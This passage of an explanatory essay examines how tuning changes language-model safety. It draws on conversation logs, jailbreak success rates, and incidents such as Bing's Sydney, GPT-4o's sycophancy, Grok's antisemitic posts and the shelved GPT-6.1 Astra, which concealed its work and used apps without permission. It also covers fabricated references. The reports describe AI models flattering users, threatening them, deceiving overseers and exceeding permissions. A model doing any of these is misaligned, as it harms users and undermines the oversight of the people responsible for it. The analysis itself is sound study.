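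Even the results from before tuning need careful interpretation, because modern base models have often already had a little tuning. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added instructions and worked-out reasoning to the later part of Olmo 3's base training, much as Galactica's developers had mixed task prompts into theirs. And although 39% of the base model's answers were harmful, the other 61% weren't necessarily refusals, since a base model may fail to help simply because its output drifts off topic.

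### Whether a good prompt would do as well

Tuning would deserve less of the credit if a few well-chosen words before the user's message had the same effect. OpenAI tested this by giving GPT-3 a prefix with examples of instructions and good responses. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best wording, and OpenAI used the prefix that the reward model scored highest. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the prefix, and 85% of the time when it didn't.

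The reward model's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the prompt achieved. A preference rate of 85% corresponds to a gap of 1.73 points between two responses, and 71% to a gap of 0.90. By this estimate, a prompt that took two hours to find recovered nearly half of what tuning had gained. A longer search would probably have found a better prompt.

Prompting did less for truthfulness. OpenAI also told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. This raised the share of GPT-3's TruthfulQA answers that were true from 28% to 57%, but the share that were both true and informative fell from 25% to 23%, so the extra true answers were uninformative. Without that instruction, 69% of InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative.

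An instruction to be respectful lowered InstructGPT's toxicity score but did not change GPT-3's. InstructGPT had been tuned to follow such instructions, so some of what people credit to good prompting depends on earlier tuning.

Prompting did very little to protect models against hostile users. Anthropic had earlier found that its prompt of 14 example conversations made models less toxic, especially the largest ones. Ganguli and colleagues expected the same result with their crowdworkers, but the prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. They suggested that the results differed because the earlier test used fixed prompts, which were less adversarial than a person in conversation. Their result is the better guide to how a prompted base model would have behaved on Twitter.

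The two methods also overlap. For Llama 2, Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before risky prompts, collected the safer replies, and trained the model to give those replies without the sentence. Meta kept a new reply only when its safety reward model scored it higher than the original reply, because the extra sentence sometimes made a good answer vague.

### How durable the change is

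Tuning changes a model's tendencies without removing its abilities, and the old behaviour can return. Latif and colleagues cite earlier studies in which further training weakened a model's refusals, even when the new data were harmless. Other studies they cite found that safe behaviour depends heavily on the first few tokens of a response, so a model that starts an unsafe response may well continue it.

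Latif and colleagues' main example is VibeThinker-3B, a small model whose developers had trained an existing tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reason better. On 200 harmful requests, 10.5% of the original model's responses were unsafe, compared with 15.4% of VibeThinker's. Latif and colleagues then reduced VibeThinker's share to 9.9% by training it on only 30 prompts. The same AI model judged responses in both the training and the test, which may make the result look better than it is. If the result holds, a model can easily lose safe behaviour during further training, but fairly little additional training can restore it.

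A model's safety can change without any change to its weights. Qwen3, another open model family, lets users switch written reasoning on and off. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes, and all of them gave harmful answers more often with reasoning on. The increases ranged from 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

The wording of a request makes a much bigger difference. The researchers put the SORRY-Bench requests to 17 model configurations in 20 different styles. One small tuned model complied with 13.1% of the original requests, and with 91.5% when they were put in the most effective style. Wording had less effect on larger commercial models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 complied with between 17% and 23% of the originals, according to the test's rather strict judge, and with between 26% and 59% in the most effective style for each model.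 A developer can therefore report a low failure rate in good faith, while users can find a much higher one by wording their requests differently.

### From test prompts to real users

None of these experiments measures how often a tuned model misbehaves in public. The researchers chose the prompts, and for safety tests they chose harmful ones. A fall from 39.0% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench is a tenfold improvement on requests that most users never make. If 1% of all requests were of that kind, and the model handled all others well, the overall failure rate would fall from 0.39% to 0.039%. If the service then became famous and the share of harmful requests rose to 10%, the rate would return to 0.39%. BlenderBot 3 had a shift of this kind in its first week.

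OpenAI's test of InstructGPT came closest to real use, because it used prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Contractors checked each response for violent or sexual content, bad advice and other faults. Most of these faults were so rare in both the tuned and untuned models that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between them. Customers had seldom seen such faults in GPT-3, so they would have noticed the change in helpfulness far more than any change in safety. They were also not typical of the public, since OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts.

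The tests also tend to be shorter than real conversations. Latif and colleagues judged a single reply to each request. Meta's human raters compared Llama 2's chat version with rival chat models on about 2,000 hostile prompts. They found that unsafe responses were more common in conversations with several turns. Falcon, one of the rivals, did especially well on single messages, mainly because its answers were so short, but much worse in longer exchanges.

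Filters still make it hard to tell how much tuning contributes. Latif and colleagues sent the AILuminate requests to GPT-5.5 and counted 17.6% of the responses as safe because they came back empty or were blocked by OpenAI's systems. Meta's *Llama 2* paper acknowledges the wider problem, stating that fully understanding a model's effects on people would require studying finished products in use.

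## Tuned assistants in public use: conversation logs and incidents

Since 2023, researchers have published more than two million real conversations between members of the public and tuned assistants. These logs cover some of what laboratory tests miss. ChatGPT almost certainly did not behave several times worse than BlenderBot 3, although a direct comparison of their headline rates suggests that it did.

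### The people and the detectors behind the logs

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from April to August 2023, collected on a free website where people could chat with 25 language models or compare two side by side. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses. Users did not have to register, and coding was the most common subject. Many users had come to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reanalyses the 777,453 English conversations and treats them as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

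For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models, with no account required, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected about 1.04 million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses, most often in the United States, Russia and China. About three-quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5 and the rest used GPT-4. In a sample of English conversations, 62% opened with a request for creative writing or similar help. The site reached the models through OpenAI's API, so the logs don't reflect any extra protections on OpenAI's own website.

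Neither team had people rate the messages. Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI Moderation, a classifier that checks text for sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. Zhao and colleagues added Detoxify, an open-source classifier of abusive language, and counted a message as toxic if it scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are their results for WildChat:

| Flagged by | Users' messages | Chatbot's messages |
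|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Either | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| Both | 3.73% | 2.50% |

The two classifiers agreed on only 38% of the replies that at least one of them flagged. When Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier must miss many toxic replies.

OpenAI Moderation flagged something in 5% of the conversations Zheng and colleagues studied, and they expected the true share to be higher. They collected 110 messages, most of them toxic, that the classifier had not flagged. The classifier's next version scored only 0.36 out of 1 on these messages.

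### Why ChatGPT looks worse than BlenderBot 3

The 6.58% rate for replies in WildChat is six times the 1.1% that crowdworkers found for BlenderBot 3. Most of the gap is probably because the two studies counted different things.

OpenAI Moderation classified 88.5% of the user messages it flagged in WildChat as sexual. If a user asks for an erotic story and gets one, the classifier may flag both the request and the reply, even though the user got what they asked for. BlenderBot 3 users who received a remark about rich Jews had usually not asked for it. WildChat's rate of flagged messages therefore combines content that users requested with offensive content that they didn't, and a chatbot that complies with more of these requests will have a higher rate.

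If sexual content makes up the same share of flagged replies as of flagged user messages, OpenAI Moderation flagged only roughly 0.6% of replies for anything else (5.18% × 0.115). That matches BlenderBot 3's rate in ordinary conversations, but the match means little because users also requested many of the violent or hateful replies.

Meta also relied on crowdworkers to decide whether a message was inappropriate, while WildChat's replies were checked by a classifier, which responds to features of the text and may flag a novelist's murder scene. WildChat replies averaged 441 tokens, and BlenderBot 3 usually wrote a sentence or two, so each WildChat reply had far more text that could trigger the classifier. BlenderBot 3's filters had also replaced many bad replies before users saw them.

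Comparing users' messages with the chatbot's provides a partial check, since each dataset used the same judge for both. Crowdworkers rated 10.3% of BlenderBot 3 users' messages inappropriate, about nine times the bot's rate. In WildChat, classifiers flagged a similar share of users' messages, but that was only 1.6 times the chatbot's rate. This is consistent with OpenAI's models often going along with requests while BlenderBot 3 changed the subject.

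The choice of conversations can outweigh other influences on the rate of flagged replies. Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI Moderation on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people had chosen to share, and it flagged 0.28% of the replies. The rate in WildChat was 18 times higher, even though the classifier was the same and the chatbots came from the same company.

Because BlenderBot 3's conversations are also public, researchers could run the same classifiers on both sets or pay crowdworkers to rate both. They would still have to read through a million conversations to separate the replies users had asked for from those they hadn't.

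### Different models on the same site

LMSYS-Chat-1M allows a better comparison because its users chatted with many models on one website and a single classifier checked every message. The table gives the share of conversations in which the classifier flagged at least one message. The last column gives the results of a separate test, in which Zheng and colleagues took 50 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) from the logs and sent them to each model.

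| Model | Conversations | Flagged user message | Flagged reply | Jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% | 16% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 34% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 66% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 74% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% | not tested |

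All seven models had been tuned, but Vicuna and Alpaca had no training aimed at safety. Vicuna-13B produced flagged replies in about 15 times as many conversations as Llama-2-13B-chat, although users sent both models flagged messages about equally often. The jailbreak test, which removes differences between users, ranks the models in nearly the same order. This is good evidence from outside the laboratory that safety data matter more than tuning in itself. The drawback was that a smaller Llama 2 chat model refused nearly every request to help moderate content, apparently because the material was offensive.

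Vicuna-33B appears eight times worse than Vicuna-13B, mostly because its users sent flagged messages in seven times as many conversations. Zheng and colleagues suspected that scripts had submitted some of the near-identical prompts on the site, so a few people may have produced much of this difference.

Jailbreaks in WildChat were also concentrated among few users. One prompt for erotica appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. Another, which Zhao and colleagues labelled "4chan user", asked the tuned model to play a member of the forum whose users had set out to corrupt Tay. It appeared 408 times, and 61% of the replies to it were toxic.

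### Changes over time, and newer logs

In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of the chatbot's messages than of users' messages in WildChat. The chatbot's share fell sharply after June and then kept declining. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to OpenAI's 27 June model update.

They are probably right, but the mix of models, and perhaps of users, also changed at about the same time, because the researchers suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October to save money. The decline continued after GPT-4 came back, which suggests that the suspension was not the whole cause. Both the old and new models had been tuned, so the decline is evidence that OpenAI improved an already tuned system, much as Meta did with BlenderBot 3x.

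*ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations from five more recent assistants and gives each an average Detoxify toxicity score: 0.041 for Claude, 0.026 for Grok, 0.015 for Gemini and ChatGPT, and 0.009 for Perplexity. These averages don't show how often an assistant failed, because a score of 0.04 could mean that 4% of messages were extremely toxic or that every message scored slightly above zero.

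The ranking is surprising given Claude-2's results in 2023, and it may reflect what people used each assistant for more than how the assistants behaved. The results also depend on the classifier. On four of the five platforms, Detoxify flagged users' messages more often than OpenAI Moderation did, while OpenAI Moderation flagged the assistants' replies more often. Choosing Detoxify would therefore make the assistants on those platforms look better, even if a researcher chose it in good faith.

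Classifiers like these mainly detect abusive or sexual text. They could have flagged the antisemitic posts that Grok made in July 2025, but probably not the flattery that led OpenAI to undo a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Reports of individual incidents cover failures a classifier would miss, and often include the maker's explanation of the cause.

### Bing's "Sydney" persona

Microsoft opened a chat mode in its Bing search engine to a limited group on 7 February 2023. It ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the web. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it became argumentative or threatening. It gave one user a wrong release date for a film, then insisted that the year was still 2022. When a user who had published its hidden instructions asked what it thought of him, it found his tweets and replied that its rules were "more important than not harming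 you". In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

"Sydney" was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot and appeared in those hidden instructions. Microsoft had been testing versions under that name in India. On 23 November 2022, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot's replies were hostile. This was six days after Meta took down Galactica and a week before ChatGPT came out.

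Microsoft said that long sessions could confuse the model and lead it to answer in a tone the company had not intended. Ten days after the launch, it limited conversations to five turns and had the chatbot end them if a user asked about its feelings. A limit like this reduces the total number of bad replies only if the risk per message rises as a conversation goes on; otherwise, users would get the same number spread over more conversations. Meta later found in tests of Llama 2 that longer conversations produced more unsafe replies, which makes Microsoft's explanation plausible.

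Microsoft has not disclosed how much tuning the early GPT-4 model behind Sydney had received. The incident is therefore weak evidence either that tuning fails under pressure or that Microsoft released an unfinished model.

Microsoft had pulled Tay after 16 hours, but it did not withdraw this chatbot. Many users complained that the limits had made it useless, and the company gradually relaxed them to 30 turns. The model behind Sydney stayed in service for a year and a half, and people could reach it through one of the chatbot's settings until August 2024.

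### GPT-4o and the flattery update

The clearest case of tuning causing a failure came in April 2025. On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

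OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The GPT‑4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler reason, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

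OpenAI has not published the weights, but a small change in them can reverse which reply scores higher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and users' ratings 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.2 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it scores 0.2 points lower, and training then pushes the model towards flattery on every similar prompt.

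Users' approval misled OpenAI a second time when it tested the update. A small group of users tried the new version before launch and seemed to like it, but their approval was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please users too much. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

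Other logs give reason to be careful about training on users' reactions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looked for signs of satisfaction or annoyance in users' messages from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Positive feedback was rare, and the user messages that led to it were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. This may be because people are especially pleased when they ask for something they shouldn't get and receive it. BlenderBot 3's developers had already found that general feedback did not make a small model safer with hostile users.

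### Grok and Tay

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users privately and also replies in public on X (formerly Twitter). In July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic messages there, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reproduces xAI's explanation that an update to the software around the model restored old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that they were live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of these instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to understand the tone and context of a user's post and reflect them in its reply.

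When somebody tags Grok in a discussion on X, the model receives the earlier posts along with xAI's instructions and writes a reply that fits both. If those posts include extremist ones and the instructions tell it to match their tone, an extremist reply becomes much more likely. Keeping the model's weights fixed doesn't prevent this, because a hostile user can still supply part of the input for a reply that thousands of people will read.

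The resemblance to Tay is close in some respects:

| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Public account on Twitter | Public account on the same network, now called X |
| Hostile input | Users dictated text with "repeat after me" and asked loaded questions | Extremist posts in the discussions it joined, and provocative prompts |
| Type of output | Much of it copied from users; some composed by the bot | Composed by the model |
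| Duration | About 16 hours online | Faulty instructions live for 16 hours |
| What the maker withdrew | The whole chatbot | Public replies on X; private chat stayed available |
| Maker's explanation | A coordinated attack on a vulnerability | Old instructions restored by mistake |

Grok's case is worse than Tay's in one way. Tay's offensive posts could be blamed on a crude copying function, but Grok wrote its own, and it was a modern tuned model that could presumably have explained what was wrong with them.

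xAI's first response to the Grok posts was a check that Tay had also needed nine years earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

### Whether to blame the tuning or the instructions

xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, the incident counts against the people who wrote and restored the instructions, and leaves the tuning in the clear. There is something to this. The trouble began after a change of instructions, and xAI's remedy was to remove them.

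But the company's own statements are not fully consistent. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", a tendency that tuning shapes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also points to a line that xAI added to Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek concludes that Grok's training and the material it drew on probably both played a part.

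Neither instruction asked for praise of Hitler. A model with firmer safety training might have responded to them with only rude jokes about politicians. xAI could test this by giving Grok the same discussions with and without the old instructions, and outsiders could try both versions on other companies' models. The instructions would be nearly the whole cause if every model wrote antisemitic replies, but Grok's tuning would also be a substantial cause if only Grok did.

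Grok's incidents probably came from a mixture of its instructions and its tuning, since tuning had made InstructGPT follow offensive instructions more readily than GPT-3 did. An operator who gives bad instructions can therefore get worse results from a tuned model than from an untuned one. Grok is strong evidence that tuning doesn't protect the public from an operator's mistakes, but much weaker evidence about how a tuned model behaves under sensible instructions, which Grok presumably had for most of its time on X.

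### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before launch

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before the public had used it. The company had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was shelved because it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back.

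*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a model that concealed what it had or hadn't done during a task and used outside services without permission. These are faults of a system that acts on a user's behalf, which none of the three systems withdrawn before ChatGPT did. A crowdworker checking the model's replies for offensive remarks would probably have passed all of them.

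The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o rollback to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even if other measurements looked good. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, and had raised its alignment thresholds, the standards of behaviour a model must meet.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company made the decision alone and has strong financial reasons to decide the other way next time. Jackson also reports that OpenAI will keep using the same base model for later versions, which suggests the company thinks it can fix the problem in later training. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a successor, seven weeks later.

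Shelving a model protects the public but leaves outsiders with little to study. Outsiders could read and debate Tay's tweets and Galactica's articles, but for GPT-6.1 Astra they depend mostly on OpenAI's description of its own tests.

### Incidents without a denominator

A list of incidents can't show whether assistants are getting better, because the number of incidents that become known depends on three things:

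known incidents = N × p × r

Here N is the number of replies, p is the share that go badly wrong, and r is the share of those failures that somebody reports. Tuning is meant to lower p, but N has grown enormously.

At the crowdworkers' rate, BlenderBot 3 sent about 30,000 inappropriate messages in its first 15 weeks, or 2,000 a week. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If each user received only ten replies a week and one reply in a million went badly wrong, ChatGPT would produce 9,000 bad replies a week, more than four times as many as BlenderBot 3, even though each reply would be 11,000 times less likely to fail. The failure rate is the right measure for judging tuning, but the total also matters for judging harm, because a low rate doesn't help the people who receive the bad replies.

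The share that gets reported, r, also varies. Strangers saw Grok's posts as soon as it published them, while most bad replies in private chats are seen only by the user. Reporters lose interest in familiar failures, so a drop in news stories doesn't necessarily mean that assistants have improved.

Incident databases have these problems too, along with some of their own. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor based on press articles. Its entry *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records a postponed launch as a "hazard" because the model could plausibly have caused harm. The monitor separates hazards from incidents, but anyone who added up all its entries would count a company's caution as a failure.

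Failures per update are sometimes a better measure than failures per message. The GPT-4o and Grok failures came from single changes that altered the system's behaviour for everybody at once. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it had to undo one. A failure rate of roughly one in five is poor, though five updates are too few to predict much about the next one.

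OpenAI has published at least one comparison of models that gives the number of tasks tested. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released shortly before GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation, produced about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Jackson cites simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be right, since a model may misbehave less during routine coding but more when there is something to attack.

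## Fabricated references since Galactica

Fabricated references were the easiest part of Galactica's false scholarship for outsiders to count, and researchers began counting them in ChatGPT's answers within months of its launch. In early 2023, about half of ChatGPT's references were fabricated. Good models with web search have since cut the rate to about 6 or 7%, even on difficult questions. Search clearly contributed to the fall, but it is much harder to establish how much tuning contributed, because none of the audits compares a base model with its tuned version.

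### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a short paper with at least five scholarly sources on each of 42 subjects typical of first-year university courses, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. They searched for all 636 references in Google Scholar, library catalogues, publishers' websites and other places. They counted a reference as real if its title and author roughly matched an actual work, so a wrong date or journal was an error but not a fabrication.

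| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated | 55% | 18% |
| Fabricated, book chapters only | 70% | 70% |
| Substantive errors, among the real ones | 43% | 24% |

By these figures, only 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of substantive errors. GPT-4 also cited nearly twice as many works per paper, so its papers still contained an average of 1.8 fabricated references, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5.

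*LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) attributes Galactica's invented citations partly to its lack of instruction tuning. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit that explanation well, because OpenAI had instruction-tuned it and it still invented more than half of its references.

### Later models answering from memory

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models without search for references in four academic fields and checked 69,557 of them against three scholarly databases. The share with no match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

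Those figures are probably too high. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100, mostly on how closely its title matched a real one, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. But when another model searched the web for 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, it found 71 to be genuine. With the threshold at 65, the rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%. Most of the references that still failed were garbled versions of real titles, and only about 2.5% of all references resembled no indexed publication.

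In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 40 areas of computer science and got much worse results. Half of the references were invalid, with rates from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The researchers told the models to give an exact number of references and not to apologize, so a model that followed its instructions could not decline.

Two models appear in both audits. With search off, DeepSeek V3.1 had similar rates in each, at 14.0% by Naser's looser standard and 14.7% in *GhostCite*. Llama 4 Maverick's rates were 11.8% and 44.2%. Two tests of the same model can therefore differ nearly as much as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in a single test, so rates from different audits can't safely be combined into a trend.

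*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 7.1% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines were fabricated, and that fewer than half were correct in every detail. An earlier study of GPT-4o mini found 7.9%, but it used different prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions, so the small difference may have nothing to do with the models.

### How Galactica compares

The full-sized Galactica's citation scores can't be turned into a fabrication rate, because Taylor and colleagues counted only matches to one expected paper.

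ChatGPT also had an easier task. Walters and Wilder let it cite anything relevant to a broad subject, whereas Galactica had to find the particular paper the human authors had chosen, however obscure. ChatGPT could therefore stick to famous works, and Naser found that chatbots favour them. For each model, the median real work it cited had at least 359 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical work in the same fields.

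The closest available figures come from a Galactica model about one-eighteenth of the full size, which invented titles for 54.5% of the rarest papers and none of the most common ones. GPT-3.5's 55% is an average over its answers on 42 broad subjects. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT invented fewer references at launch than Galactica had two weeks earlier.

An independent test also casts some doubt on Galactica's advantage over search engines. *Benchmark for Evaluation and Analysis of Citation Recommendation Models* (2024) tested three of the smaller Galactica models. In computer science, the best found 5.1% of the right papers within its first ten suggestions, while a keyword search found 19.4%. The full-sized model might have done much better, since Taylor and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size. Its weights are public, so researchers could still give Galactica and a current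 model the same passages and look up every title they suggest.

### Models with search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on search because it tested the same models with and without it. The researchers based questions on research papers, half of them little-cited, and held three-turn conversations in which the models had to cite sources. An AI judge then looked up and read each source. The judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether a reference was sound and 88% on whether the source supported the claim.

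| Model | Failed references: no search → search | Claims the source did not support: no search → search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the failed references but did much less to make models describe their sources correctly. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because models often can't open the PDFs their searches find. Misdescribing a real paper is arguably worse for readers than fabricating a reference, because they can discover a fabricated reference by looking it up but have to read a real paper to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

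*GhostCite* found no consistent benefit from search. The average rate of invalid references across the models tested was 52.7% without search and 54.8% with it, and GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. However, the researchers reached all the models through a third-party service and switched on step-by-step reasoning at the same time as search. Fan and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because they used the companies' own search tools and changed nothing else.

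Models with search can still invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems and found that between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited had probably never existed. These links were dead, and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of them. An invented address may accompany a real paper, so these figures don't measure how often the systems fabricated references.

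Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking links, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for each. GPT-5.1's rate dropped from 16.0% to 0.6%. The much smaller GPT-5-nano also used the tool, but kept proposing addresses already flagged. Checking therefore helps only if the model acts on the result or ordinary software deletes the bad references. Meta could have used such software for Galactica, with its own index of papers.

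Fabricated references still appear in the scientific literature, even though the tools have improved. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. That total can rise even while the error rate falls if people use the tools more.

### Why models invent references

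Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a base model will produce falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true. They start by using the model as a judge. It sees a mixture of true statements and random plausible falsehoods, half of each, and calls a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above a set threshold. They then prove this relationship:

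error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. There are usually far more false ones, so the ratio is small. δ measures a form of miscalibration that ordinary training on text keeps small. If a model misclassifies 15% of the titles in some obscure field, at least about 30% of the titles it writes there will be false.

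Judging whether a statement is true is especially hard when the facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of grammar from many examples, but it can't work out somebody's birthday from other people's birthdays. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

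A model can learn what titles in a field sound like, but, as with birthdays, it has to memorise which references exist. This fits Galactica's errors, which were most common for papers that rarely appeared in its training data. It also fits *GhostCite*'s finding that 28% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, since papers from 2025 seldom or never appeared in the models' training data.

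A model could avoid these errors by admitting ignorance, but it rarely sees examples of this in scientific papers, because authors don't write "I don't know" where a reference belongs. Tuning could provide those examples. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage admitting ignorance, because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

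They propose telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model's confidence in a title is 60%, its expected score for giving that title is −3 points (0.6 − 0.4 × 9), so it does better to decline.

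Human raters may also encourage guessing. Suppose a contractor compares an answer containing five precise references with one that reads "I don't know of any." Looking up the references takes time, and the confident answer seems more helpful. If the contractor prefers it without checking them, the reward model learns to give higher scores to precise references whether or not they exist.

Preference tuning can make models more or less factual, depending on what the preferences reward. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found that standard DPO raised Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate from 18.2% to 23.8% and also made two of Google's Gemma models worse. A version of DPO that took factual accuracy into account lowered the rate for every model tested, including from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-8B.

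### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance should be correct. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on US medical licensing questions, answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96% were correct 93% of the time. When GPT-3.5 was about equally confident, it was correct only 55% of the time.

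OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the tuned model was less so. Kalai and colleagues reprint this result. The comparison isolates the effect of tuning, but choosing between four given answers is very different from recalling a paper's title.

Worse calibration also doesn't necessarily lead to more fabrication. A calibrated model that assigns 60% probability to each title it gives will get 40% of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid errors by responding only when it can answer correctly and declining otherwise, but that such a model would not be calibrated in their sense. Calibration matters for references mainly because it would let software flag doubtful titles by their low probability, and overconfidence makes those flags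 less useful.

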